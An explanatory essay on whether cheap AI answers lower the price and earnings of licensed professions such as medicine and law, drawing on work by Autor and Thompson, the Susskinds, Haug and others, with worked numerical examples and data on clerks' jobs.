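# Does AI make professional knowledge less valuable? Cheap expertise and the future of licensed professions

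## What professional knowledge is and why some professions control access to it

Doctors, lawyers, accountants and other professionals are paid for knowledge that most of their clients lack. In many countries, the law also reserves certain acts for members of some of these professions, such as prescribing medicine or arguing another person's case in court. AI chatbots now supply much of the same knowledge for free or for a few cents an answer, but with few exceptions they have no legal authority to perform the reserved acts.

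A woman who has had bladder infections before wakes up with the same burning pain. She describes it to a chatbot, which asks whether she is pregnant or has a fever or back pain. She says no. The chatbot replies that she probably has a simple infection, names the antibiotic that doctors usually try first, and lists the signs that should send her to a hospital. Even if all of this is right, in most of the United States she still cannot buy the antibiotic without a prescription. She books an appointment, and a clinician asks the same questions, reaches the same conclusion and signs the prescription. Did the chatbot's answer make the clinician's knowledge less valuable? And what happens to a profession if people still need its approval but may no longer need its advice?

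In June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 5% found it of little or no help, though patients who find an answer helpful may not know whether it was correct. Most users seem to consult chatbots in addition to doctors, but some use them instead. In a late 2025 Gallup survey reported by HealthDay (2026), 27% of recent users said they had not wanted to pay for a visit, and 14% said they could not.

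The public also draws a line between advice and authority, though not quite where the law does. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, describes an October 2026 Pew survey in which majorities were content for AI to refill prescriptions, but patients still wanted a trained human to make the diagnosis.

### Three meanings of value

In this debate, "value" can mean several things, which do not necessarily rise or fall together. It can mean the benefit to the client, such as being cured of an infection. It can mean the price of the knowledge, such as the fee for a doctor's appointment. Or it can mean the professional's earnings, which depend on the fee, the number of patients, and the cost of running a practice.

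Water and diamonds are the textbook example of how price can differ from usefulness. Nobody survives a week without water, yet tap water costs almost nothing, while a diamond, which anybody can do without, costs thousands of dollars. This is because price depends on the usefulness of one more unit rather than of the whole supply. A household that already has enough to drink will use the next litre on the garden, and will pay only what watering the garden is worth. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last one on the market goes to someone who will pay a great deal for it.

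The MIT labour economist David Autor applies this to work in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (2024), where he writes that a skill commands a price only if it serves a valuable goal and is scarce. He compares the old paradox with what he calls the "Syndrome paradox", after the villain of the film *The Incredibles*, who wants to make everyone super so that no one will be. If chatbots make sound medical answers as plentiful as tap water, each answer will be as useful as before, but its price may collapse. A falling price is therefore no evidence that the knowledge has become less useful. The total benefit to patients could grow, because people who used to go without would now get an answer.

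Earnings depend on how much work a professional sells as well as on its price. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a lawyer charges $600 for a simple will and writes four a week, which brings in $2,400. With AI drafting she can write fifteen a week, but competition pushes the fee down to $200. After this two-thirds fall in price, she takes in $3,000 if fifteen clients turn up and $1,600 if only eight do. To summarise what the labour market pays for learning in a single number, economists often use the return to schooling, which is the percentage by which pay rises with one more year of education and so measures only earnings.

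Prices fall furthest with commoditisation, when buyers come to treat suppliers as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. Many people buy generic ibuprofen this way, but few choose a surgeon like this.

### Expertise and what it costs to supply

Expertise is the knowledge or skill that a task requires. It earns a premium only under the two conditions above, which Autor and Thompson (2026) illustrate in *Expertise* by comparing two American occupations. Crossing guards have median earnings of $36,370 a year and air traffic controllers $137,380. Both prevent collisions, and a careless crossing guard can get a child killed, so the stakes alone do not explain the gap. But almost any adult could quickly learn to guard a crossing, while controllers need long training that many candidates fail. Similarly, blood pressure readings are vital on a hospital ward, but taking them pays little because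 a nursing assistant can do it, as can a patient with a cuff from the pharmacy. Interpreting an ultrasound scan of the heart pays more because far fewer people can do it.

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, here one more answer or consultation. A physician's training takes over a decade, but that time and money are already spent when a patient walks in. The marginal cost of the consultation is mostly the 15 minutes that the physician can't give to anyone else, and the thousandth patient takes about as long as the first. A chatbot is also very expensive to build, but each additional answer needs only a little computing, and one model can serve thousands of patients at once.

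Some of what a nurse knows is in books, such as the dose of paracetamol for a child of a given weight. That is codified knowledge, which people can write down, teach and copy. Practice-based knowledge, also called tacit knowledge, is judgement that people gain by doing the work and mostly cannot put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the monitor shows anything, but struggle to say what she noticed.

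Older software could take on roughly the codified part of professional knowledge and left the rest to people. Programmers had to spell out every rule, and nobody can spell out how to ride a bicycle or recognise a friend in a baby photograph. Autor and Thompson (2026) remark in *Beyond Job Displacement* that before AI, the main "tools" that could learn from experience were work animals. Current AI systems learn from examples, so they can acquire some skills that no one has ever written down. But they need a record of those examples, and a good deal of what happens at a patient's bedside is never recorded.

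Employers hire a person to do a task bundle, the whole set of hard and easy tasks that a job requires. Autor and Thompson point out that a radiologist reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians, manages staff, documents findings and keeps up with research. A nurse's bundle might range from adjusting a drip to making sure that someone has phoned the family. In Autor and Thompson's formal model, a worker who lacks the expertise for any part of the bundle produces nothing in that occupation. In real jobs such a worker may still produce something, but the assumption helps explain why a hospital cannot fill a radiologist's post with someone who can do only the easy tasks.

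Most studies of AI and work use a score called AI exposure, which measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. This score is also hard to interpret because each occupation is a bundle of tasks. Autor and Thompson object that economists habitually equate exposure with job loss, even though an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks can end up requiring either more expertise or less.

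### Licences, certificates and registers

Professional work can be scarce because few people manage to learn it or because the law allows few people to do it. A chatbot can relieve a shortage of knowledge, but it cannot by itself relieve a shortage caused by legal limits on who may practice.

The occupational licence is the strictest form of permission. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a credential from a government agency that gives an individual legal authority to do a specific job, usually after an examination. Anyone who does the work without one breaks the law. State certification protects only a job title, so others may do the same work under another name. Registration requires practitioners to put their names on an official list, but they don't need any particular qualification.

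Private organisations can also grant certificates. *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (Kleiner, 2017) reports that in Britain a non-profit industry body usually grants them, and that practitioners may work without one. In the United States, a physician with a state licence may legally treat heart disease without a specialist board's certificate in cardiology, although hospitals and insurers often require one.

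Job titles are a poor guide to how an occupation is regulated. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) warns that some occupations with "certified" in the title require a licence. Certified public accountants are an example, and American registered nurses also hold licences.

About 20% of US workers have an active licence, twice the share who belong to a union. Carollo and colleagues estimate that licensing laws covered about 5% of the workforce in 1950 and cover over 20% now. They also found that licensing eventually replaced more than half of the milder certification and registration policies, and that states seldom repealed licensing laws. The official reason for licensing is to protect the public, but restricting entry can also raise the pay of people who already have a licence.

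A professional licence covers only a defined scope of practice, which is the list of acts the law lets the licence holder perform, and under whose supervision. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training in diagnosis and treatment, may run their own clinics in some US states but need a formal agreement with a physician in others. A nurse practitioner who moves to another state may therefore lose permission to do work she still knows how to do.

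The main reserved acts in the United States look roughly like this, with many differences between states:

| Profession | Acts the law reserves | What others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Most surgery; diagnosing, treating and prescribing across the whole of medicine | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and prescribe within limits |
| Registered nurses | Making the full nursing assessment and care plan; giving many intravenous medicines on a prescriber's order | Aides wash and feed patients and take readings |
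| Pharmacists | Making the final check on a prescription and supervising its dispensing | Technicians count and label under supervision |
| Lawyers | Advising other people on their own legal cases; representing them in most courts | Anyone may represent themselves; paralegals draft under a lawyer's supervision |
| Auditors (certified public accountants) | Signing the audit opinion on a company's accounts | Anyone may keep the books |

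A gatekeeping profession is an occupation whose members alone may provide or authorise something. The power to authorise is more interesting because it binds people other than the client. A woman with an infection can decide that a chatbot's advice is good enough for her, but a pharmacist still needs to see a prescription. Similarly, a bank or a stock exchange needs an auditor's opinion.

She also can't easily judge what she paid for. If the pain goes away, the antibiotic may have cured her, or the infection may have cleared up on its own. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality, or whether it was necessary, even after receiving it.

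### What an AI answer costs in late 2026

AI systems can now do much of the written work of the professions, though not dependably from start to finish. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows the model, released in the autumn, filling in an income tax return and formatting a legal document. The model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) interprets this score as a sign that lawyers cannot yet rely on such agents with only minimal checks. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Scores are higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from many occupations. Fortune (2025) reported that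 the much older GPT-5.2 equalled or beat human experts on it 70.9% of the time, though clinical work needs separate trials.

The price is easier to estimate. OpenAI charges by the token, which is on average a little shorter than an English word. At the November 2026 rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list for developers, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. Suppose the patient's question and history take 1,000 tokens, the model's reasoning, which is billed as output, takes 5,000, and the answer takes another 1,000. The input costs 0.8 cents and the output 24 cents, for a total of about 25 cents. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol would charge about 6 cents. A version of Astra for legal work costs the same as the general one, and a spoken conversation costs 5 cents a minute. OpenAI's own marginal cost is presumably lower than these prices.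 The prices cover only the answer, and not anyone to check it or take responsibility for it.

People who study the professions disagree about what will happen as AI makes expert answers cheap. Some expect professional fees and pay to fall because clients won't keep paying a premium for knowledge anyone can get for cents. Autor and Thompson hold that the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over, since pay tends to rise in an occupation that loses its easy tasks and fall in one that loses its hard ones. Autor (2024) argues that AI, if used well, could let a larger group of workers, such as nurses, make some of the decisions now reserved for doctors and other elite experts. Others expect the established professions to keep their position because clients also pay for things cheap answers don't provide, including trust, a person they can hold liable and a signature the law accepts.

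## The case that cheap knowledge lowers the value of professional knowledge

A tenant moves out of her flat and the landlord keeps her $1,500 deposit. She can read the law on deposits online for free, and could have done so twenty years ago. But she doesn't know which clause covers her case, whether a scratched floor counts as ordinary wear, or what to write to the landlord. A lawyer knows, and might charge $300 to read the lease and write a letter. The web made legal knowledge cheap to copy, but applying it to one client still took an expert's time.

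A chatbot can now read a tenant's lease, look at her photographs of the floor, find the relevant clause and draft the letter. People who expect professional fees to fall base their argument on this change. Copying written knowledge already cost almost nothing, but clients still paid professionals to apply it to their case, and AI can now do that too. Several companies sell this service, and if clients see little difference between their answers, competition will keep prices near the marginal cost of computing. The tenant's letter might then cost her well under a dollar. Few people would pay a lawyer $300 for the same letter, so lawyers could charge less for knowing what to put in it.

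The argument holds only if the chatbot's letter is about as good as the lawyer's and the tenant believes that it is. It also applies only to the lawyer's knowledge, and she may earn most of her living from other tasks, such as negotiating or appearing in court.

### Professions as a product of print

Richard Susskind, a specialist in law and technology, and the economist Daniel Susskind made a version of this argument years before ChatGPT. In *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018), which summarises their 2015 book, they argue that professions exist because nobody can know everything, so people need somewhere to turn for "practical expertise", the knowledge, experience and skill that solve problems like the tenant's. Society therefore struck a "grand bargain" with the professions. It gave them the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services, and trusted each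 of them to look after its own expertise. The Susskinds call professions gatekeepers in this sense, which is broader than the legal power to authorise a prescription.

They think this bargain suited a society that kept its knowledge in print. A patient who has not studied medicine can do little with a medical library, so it made sense to train a few people to use it for everyone else. An internet society can share expertise without involving a professional each time. They also think the old arrangement works badly, because most people cannot afford a first-rate professional, the methods are outdated, outsiders struggle to follow what professionals are doing, and the best expertise reaches only a few people.

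Susskind and Susskind argue that any professional job consists of many tasks, though professionals often describe their work as a craft that can't be divided up. They say a good number of these tasks turn out to be routine once separated from the rest, so a cheaper worker or a program can take them over. They report that JPMorgan used a program to scan commercial loan agreements in seconds, work that had reportedly taken lawyers 360,000 hours. Almost 48 million Americans were preparing their taxes with online software instead of going to an adviser.

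The Susskinds argue that machines may be able to match experts at tasks that need judgement without copying how experts think. They call the belief that copying is necessary the "AI Fallacy", and Richard Susskind once held it himself. In the 1980s he helped to build a program that advised on a British statute, the Latent Damage Act 1986, by getting the leading expert to explain his reasoning and turning it into rules. On this approach, nobody could automate a skill that its holder couldn't explain, and the chess champion Garry Kasparov could not have explained his intuition. IBM's Deep Blue still beat him in 1997. It considered up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player manages perhaps 100 in a turn. The Susskinds argue that clients ask for judgement because they are uncertain what to do, and that a machine may reduce that uncertainty in a different way. A Stanford system,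 for example, classified photographs of skin lesions by looking for patterns in 129,450 earlier cases. If the Susskinds are right, practice-based knowledge protects professionals less than many of them assume.

They do not expect this to end with machines working alone. Of the six ways of sharing expertise they describe, only one removes people from producing it. Others include nurse practitioners using software to diagnose and patients sharing their experience of an illness online. In the medium term they expect professionals to move to new tasks, without mass unemployment, but in the long run they expect machines to replace more and more of the traditional work. Most of their examples show that a machine can do a task, but not that the profession earned less afterwards.

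### A forecast from the 1970s

The American sociologist Marie Haug made a similar forecast in 1973, when many of her colleagues believed that almost every occupation was becoming a profession. She hypothesised the opposite, which she called deprofessionalisation. Under her hypothesis, computers would store specialist knowledge and let outsiders retrieve it, and better-educated clients would stop taking the expert's word on trust.

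*The Erosion of Professional Authority* (Haug, 1976) examines whether doctors in Britain and the Soviet Union were losing authority. Haug interviewed 47 people in Britain, including 15 general practitioners, and 22 in the Soviet Union, including 11 physicians. In both countries doctors said that educated patients argued more. When Haug asked the head of one Soviet clinic what would happen once every citizen had been to university, she laughed and said that all patients would then be neurotic. But doctors in both countries also controlled access to benefits outside medicine, which gave them power that didn't depend on knowing more than their patients. The sample was not random, and Haug heard mostly the doctors' side.

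In *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization*, Haug (1988) returned to the hypothesis she had proposed fifteen years earlier. She looked separately at doctors' monopoly of knowledge, their authority over patients and their freedom from outside control. She called computer technology the greatest threat to the monopoly of knowledge, and expected that knowing how to get an answer out of a computer's memory might one day be what mattered. In her view, doctors' authority had clearly weakened, since patients now openly demanded a say in decisions. Doctors had also lost some freedom, but her examples were payment rules, review boards and large health organisations, which have little to do with what patients know. She concluded that the evidence was too weak to accept the hypothesis with 95% confidence but gave no reason to reject it. Computers had not yet destroyed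 the monopoly, and she suggested looking again in about 2009.

Other sociologists were less convinced. Hafferty (1988) reported in *Theories at the Crossroads* that case studies from several countries tended to support Eliot Freidson's rival view that the medical profession was keeping its dominant position. Haug's evidence also has little bearing on money, since a patient who argues with her doctor still pays for the visit.

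### Interchangeable workers

Three theories published in 2026 try to explain how professional work could lose value even if the professionals stay in their jobs. The economists Masao Fukui, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson use coffee as one of their examples. A skilled barista makes better coffee than a beginner, but an espresso machine makes the same cup whoever presses the button. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, represent a job by the formula

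output = z^s × ω^(1−s)

Here z is the quality of the firm's technology, ω is the worker's know-how, and s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardised. If one worker has twice the know-how of another, she produces 41% more when the firm has standardised half the tasks, but only 7% more when it has standardised 90% of them. In the second case, the firm has little reason to pay extra for her.

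Unlike with automation, the firm still needs somebody in the job. But it can now hire almost anyone, so it does not need to offer high pay to attract or keep a particular person. Fukui and his co-authors fitted the model to US data from the 1980s and then let firms standardise more. In the simulation, companies with at least 10,000 employees raised the standardised share from 50% to about 63%. Their output per worker rose by more than 25%, while their wages fell by about 8%.

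This might apply to a law firm. If the same AI drafts every contract, a brilliant junior lawyer and an average one hand in similar drafts. But the theory comes from fast food, warehouses and call centres, and its implications for professional pay depend on which firms standardise. If every firm standardises equally, a McDonald's worker is easy to replace but can also easily get a job at Burger King. In the model these effects cancel out, and workers keep the same share of what they produce. Pay suffers when the most productive firms standardise and the others do not.

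Some direct evidence comes from freelancers, who mostly work without the protection of a licence. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 49,610 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. They found that after ChatGPT's release, education, experience and reputation became about 7.8% less important in predicting who got work in the categories most exposed to AI, while price became about 1.1% more important. UCLA Anderson Review notes that the researchers could not fully rule out that clients had begun to post different kinds of jobs.

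### Work that someone can measure

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that whether a task can be automated now depends on whether anyone can measure the result. Economists used to think that education protected people from automation, because machines took over routine work. But if data can show whether a task went well, developers can train AI on it, however difficult or prestigious it is. As computing gets cheaper, competition pushes the price of that work, and the pay for it, towards the cost of the computing.

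A dermatologist judges from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous, and a biopsy later shows whether she was right. She also helps a frightened patient of 85 decide whether an operation is worth it, and no laboratory test can show how well she did. On this theory, the pay for judging photographs collapses first, even though it takes longer to learn than many tasks that will keep their price.

Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep earning a premium for work that nobody can measure, and for checking AI output and accepting liability for it. Doctors, they say, will be paid for guaranteeing the answer. But they consider this premium precarious. A new sensor or set of records can make a task measurable, and its price then falls like that of other measurable tasks. Experts can also cause this themselves, because each time they correct an AI's answer they may be producing training data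 for its successor. They call this the "codifier's curse". These predictions come from a theoretical model, and its assumptions include how fast professional tasks become measurable.

### What a licence certifies when judgement is plentiful

In the opinion article *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, the computer scientist Lauri Lovén (2026) argues that AI now produces "competent-looking judgment" at a marginal cost close to zero, for example by ranking job applicants, listing possible diagnoses and writing legal briefs. Lovén therefore disagrees with the many economists who have held that AI makes predictions cheap while human judgement stays scarce and so becomes more valuable. The qualification "competent-looking" matters because people used to be able to treat a well-argued opinion as a sign that its writer understood the subject, and Lovén argues that they no longer can.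 Instead, three other things become scarce: proof that somebody has checked the opinion, knowledge of where it came from, and the authority to make others accept it.

A medical licence certifies that its holder has the judgement to diagnose and treat. If a model works out the diagnosis and the doctor signs it, it is unclear what the licence has certified. Lovén points out that the law still requires the signature, so the limited number of licence holders keeps the price up while the cost of producing the answer falls sharply. Economists call the gap between the two a rent, a payment above what it takes to get the work done. He expects such rents to be politically unstable.

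He suggests several replacements. A narrower credential could certify that someone can run one AI-assisted procedure, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft on top of their licence. Another credential could make its holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign.

Lovén gives no figures for fees, but his argument exposes a gap in the simple case for falling prices. When the law reserves an act for licensed professionals, competition between AI companies cannot push its price down to the cost of computing. The woman with the bladder infection may go on paying the full fee for her prescription. If she does, the clinician's income reflects the value of the signature, and the knowledge behind it may still have lost most of its market value.

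### From lower fees to lower earnings

If fees fall, earnings depend, as with the lawyer and her wills, on how much more clients buy. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a group of professionals sells 1,000 consultations a month at $200 each, and the fee then halves. With a constant elasticity e, consultations are multiplied by 2^e and total spending by 2^(e−1).

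| | Fee | Consultations | Total spending | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $200 | 1,000 | $200,000 | |
| After, elasticity 1.5 | $100 | 2,828 | $282,800 | up 41% |
| After, elasticity 1 | $100 | 2,000 | $200,000 | none |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | $100 | 1,414 | $141,400 | down 29% |

Demand for legal letters could be quite elastic, because many tenants with a good case now give up rather than pay $300. Demand for tax returns probably isn't, since people don't file extra returns when the price falls. The same profession can sell both kinds of service.

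Higher spending does not necessarily mean higher pay for each professional. Say AI halves the time a consultation takes. With an elasticity of 1.5, the 2,828 short consultations take as long as 1,414 of the old ones, so the profession has 41% more work at the same hourly rate. If newcomers can enter easily, they will take much of the extra work. If entry is restricted, existing members can work more hours or keep the fee from falling as far. With an elasticity of 0.5, the profession has 29% less work to share.

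Another assumption in these calculations is that professionals receive the whole fee. Suppose instead that AI does most of the consultation and its owner takes $80 of every $100. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the professionals would then get about $56,600, down from $200,000. To match their old income, they would have to keep about 71% of the new spending. If clients use the chatbot without consulting a professional, the professionals get none of the spending, even if the total grows.

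How much the owner of the AI can take depends on competition. A developer pays about 25 cents for a long medical answer, which would be a tiny part of a $100 fee. As long as several companies compete, most of what professionals lose will go to clients as lower prices. A company without serious rivals could keep far more. Susskind and Susskind also worried about this, and warned that large technology companies might replace the professions as gatekeepers and put up barriers of their own.

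Professionals may also weaken each other's position by supplying the data that AI learns from. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li model workers whose employer can record their expertise and train AI on it. The workers in the model prefer to own their data individually, but each one who sells makes the employer less dependent on the rest, and all of them may end up worse off. They do best by owning the data collectively, which lets them share what they know and still benefit from the AI.

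The owners of AI can gain without workers in general losing. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share of US output paid to workers accounted for 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output enough to make up for workers' smaller share. They think further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. Pascual Restrepo models a distant future in which AI can do all the work that growth depends on. As Catalini and colleagues summarise his model, total wages end up at least as high as before AI, while labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. But these results are for whole economies, where average wages can rise even if those in one profession, such as tax advice, fall.

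### The cost of checking

An answer that may be wrong still needs checking, and this could keep prices above the cost of computing. Suppose a physician's time costs $240 an hour, so a 15-minute visit costs $60. If she can check a chatbot's answer in three minutes, the cost is $12 plus about 25 cents for computing. That total is almost fifty times the cost of the answer alone, so her knowledge still has a price. But her fee has fallen by four-fifths, and she needs five times as many patients to fill her day.

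Catalini and colleagues regard checking as the main bottleneck in an economy full of AI. In their model, a company can safely hand over a task only if AI does it for less than a worker's wage and checking the result costs less than the company is willing to spend. AI output can grow as fast as companies can buy computers, but the number of experienced checkers can't, so they expect the best checkers to become more expensive. Freelance work offers a hint of this. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites earlier Upwork research in which simple AI tasks became more common but less lucrative, while demand grew for more complex services, including reviewing and correcting AI output.

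People who expect professional knowledge to lose its value reply that AI also gets better at checking. A second model can compare the chatbot's answer with the treatment guidelines, the patient's allergies and her other medicines in a few seconds. If it does this as reliably as the physician, the $12 disappears as well. Cheap checks already exist for some kinds of work. For example, a computer can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct without anyone understanding how the AI found it.

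Medical and legal answers are harder to check, partly because two AI models may make the same mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gets 500 out of 10,000 answers wrong, and a second model checks them but misses one error in ten. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 50 wrong answers get through. But if they were trained on similar data and share a blind spot that covers half of the errors, all 250 of those get through, plus 25 of the others, for a total of 275. A company that assumed the mistakes were unrelated would underestimate the number of wrong answers reaching its users by a factor of more than five.

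Companies can reduce this problem by using models with different training and by comparing answers with what later happened to the client. The comparison works better when the outcome is known sooner. A patient with a bladder infection usually knows within days whether the antibiotic has worked, and developers can use thousands of such results to improve the checker. A mistake in a will may come to light only when the client dies, perhaps thirty years later. An experienced lawyer's ability to spot such mistakes should therefore keep its value longer, provided that someone is willing to pay for it. Catalini and his co-authors doubt that companies will pay unless the law makes them bear the cost of their mistakes, because a client who can't judge the will also can't tell whether anyone checked it.

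## The case that the effect depends on which tasks are automated

A lawyer who can no longer charge $300 for a tenant's letter still negotiates with landlords, argues in court and sends out bills. Autor and Thompson argue that AI's effect on her pay depends on which of these tasks it takes over. If it takes over the billing, she can spend more of her week on work that few people can do. If it takes over the negotiating and arguing, many more people could do what is left, and competition from them would push her pay down.

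Autor and Thompson set out the full model behind this argument in the 2025 journal version of *Expertise*. They rank all tasks on a single scale of difficulty and assume that anyone who can do one task can also do every easier one. Their other main assumption is that one worker must be able to do everything in the bundle that machines don't do. This often holds even for small chores. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses, because only the traveller knows what the taxi was for.

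Economists had already modelled how automation takes work away from people and how it makes them more productive at the work that remains. Autor and Thompson add a third effect. Once a machine can do a task, workers no longer need to know how to do it, so people who lacked that skill can enter the job.

### A job with four tasks

Suppose a town has 100 workers, some of whom advise people selling a family business (all the numbers here are invented). Each client needs four tasks done, each taking two hours. All 100 workers could collect the client's papers, 60 could enter the figures in a tax return, 25 could work out which deductions apply, and only 5 could decide how to structure the sale. An adviser has to do all four tasks, so only 5 people qualify.

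Suppose AI now takes over one task for free. Suppose also that demand has a price elasticity of 2, so halving the fee quadruples the number of clients, and that everyone who qualifies takes up the work.

| | Before | AI takes the hardest task | AI takes the easiest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who qualify | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Hours of work per client | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Fee per client | $1,000 | $387 | $866 |
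| Pay per eight-hour day | $1,000 | $516 | $1,155 |
| Average difficulty of remaining tasks (1 to 4) | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |

Whether AI automates the hardest task or the easiest, it saves two hours per client, so each adviser can serve a third more clients. When it automates the hardest task, 20 newcomers also enter, and the fee has to fall by 61% to attract enough clients for everyone. The original advisers end up with about half their old pay. In practice, some of those 20 people would stay in better-paid jobs they already had, so pay would fall by less. When AI automates the easiest task, nobody new can enter, so the fee falls by only 13% and the advisers earn 15% more.

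### Does the pool of qualified workers shrink?

In the second case, the example has 5 qualified people both before and after the easiest task is automated, and the number stays the same in the formal model too. Yet Autor and Thompson often describe this case as one in which fewer people qualify. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that automating the easiest task leads to "a narrowing of the pool of people that do it".

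In that model, each worker has a level of expertise e between 0 and 1. Each occupation has a number φ, the difficulty of its hardest task, and machines can do all expert tasks up to a level I. A worker qualifies for an occupation if

max(e, I) ≥ φ

A worker with e = 0.5 can't work in an occupation with φ = 0.7 because she can't do its hardest task. If automation advances from I = 0.2 to I = 0.4, machines do more of the occupation's easier tasks, but the task at 0.7 still needs a person, so the same people qualify as before. She qualifies only when I reaches 0.7. Everyone else then qualifies too, because the only tasks left are "generic" ones that need no special skill.

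The harder occupation shrinks only relative to others. Autor and Thompson prove that its employment stays exactly constant. When I passes 0.4, an occupation whose hardest task was at 0.4 opens to everyone, and more workers enter it. If both occupations had 1,000 workers and the newly opened one grows to 1,500, the harder one is then two-thirds as large.

An actual fall in numbers therefore needs another explanation. One possibility is that some workers can't do their occupation's hardest task, which the model assumes never happens. A weak bookkeeper may spend her days entering figures and pass the difficult cases to a colleague. Once software enters the figures, she has no work left that she can do. In their data, Autor and Thompson also use the average difficulty of an occupation's tasks instead of the maximum, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The average rises when easy tasks disappear,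 as in the last row of the table, even though the hardest task is the same.

In the model, pay in an occupation keeps rising as machines take over its easy tasks one by one, but it drops at once to the level of unskilled work when they take over the last expert task. Professionals whose pay is rising therefore still have reason to worry, since their profession could benefit from AI for years before its pay falls.

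### Two kinds of clerk

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of work that followed fixed rules, which computers would soon follow more cheaply. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks examined stock, kept records of it and computed prices. Anyone who had simply counted the tasks open to automation would have predicted much the same future for both. Autor and Thompson found that they went in opposite directions:

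| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed in the US | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | down 31% |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | up 39% |
| Inventory clerks employed in the US | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | up 175% |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | down 13% |

Software took over accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic but left them the problems that needed specialised knowledge, such as working out why two sets of figures disagreed. The difficult part of an inventory clerk's job had been tracking stock and calculating prices. Handheld scanners and inventory systems took over that work, leaving mostly counting and stocking shelves, which almost anyone can do. In 1980, inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more.

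The average accounting clerk's pay rose, but there were fewer accounting clerks. Multiplying employment by hourly pay suggests that their combined pay fell from about $21 million an hour in 1980 to $20 million in 2018. By the same rough calculation, inventory clerks' combined pay rose from under $8 million an hour to over $18 million. Some of the growth in inventory jobs may also have come from online shopping, which needs large warehouses. That would explain why employers hired more inventory clerks, but not why they paid them less.

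### Measuring expertise by rare words

Two occupations are too few to test the model, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They used the words in official job descriptions to estimate how much expertise each task required. People tend to use a specialist word such as "elasticity" only when they expect the listener to know it, or when avoiding it would take a long explanation. The US government writes these descriptions for job-seekers and mostly avoids jargon, so a task described with a specialist word probably involves specialist knowledge.

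Autor and Thompson took word frequencies from a guide based on texts that American pupils and students read. A word counts as expert if it is rare and turns up mainly in one subject. "Elasticity" meets both conditions, while "pernicious" is rare but appears in many subjects, from law to literature. Each word's score in the guide is 10 × (log₁₀U + 4), where U is its frequency adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Color" scores 61 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times less common. Autor and Thompson reversed this scale so that rare words score high, then averaged the word scores in each task and the task scores in each occupation.

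The method makes some odd mistakes. One of physicists' tasks, devising procedures for the physical testing of materials, gets a low score because its description uses only ordinary words. The method also rates dental assistants as more expert than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Still, the scores predict pay fairly well across the whole economy. Among occupations with similarly educated workers, one standard deviation more expertise (roughly the gap between social workers and chemical technicians) went with about 14% higher pay in 1980 and 17% in 2018.

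Autor and Thompson then identified which tasks had disappeared by comparing the government's job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. Because the two sets describe even the same task in different words, they used an OpenAI text-embedding model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers. The numbers act like coordinates that place descriptions with similar meanings close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task lay within a certain distance of it, and a 2018 task as added if no 1977 task did. Among file clerks' tasks, for instance, operating a keypunch machine disappeared and entering data into a computer appeared. They chose the distance after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

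They found that a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required was associated with about 18% higher wages. The association was similar whether the occupation had lost easy tasks or gained hard ones. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in required expertise was also associated with about 5% fewer workers over a decade. Separately, occupations that gained tasks tended to grow and to pay more.

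These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore ran a second test, which used only the 1977 descriptions to predict how the average difficulty of each occupation would change if every routine task vanished. Pay later tended to rise relative to other occupations where the routine tasks had been the easy part of the job, and to fall where they had been the hard part. This is the best evidence for the model, because the prediction doesn't depend on anything that happened to the occupation after 1977.

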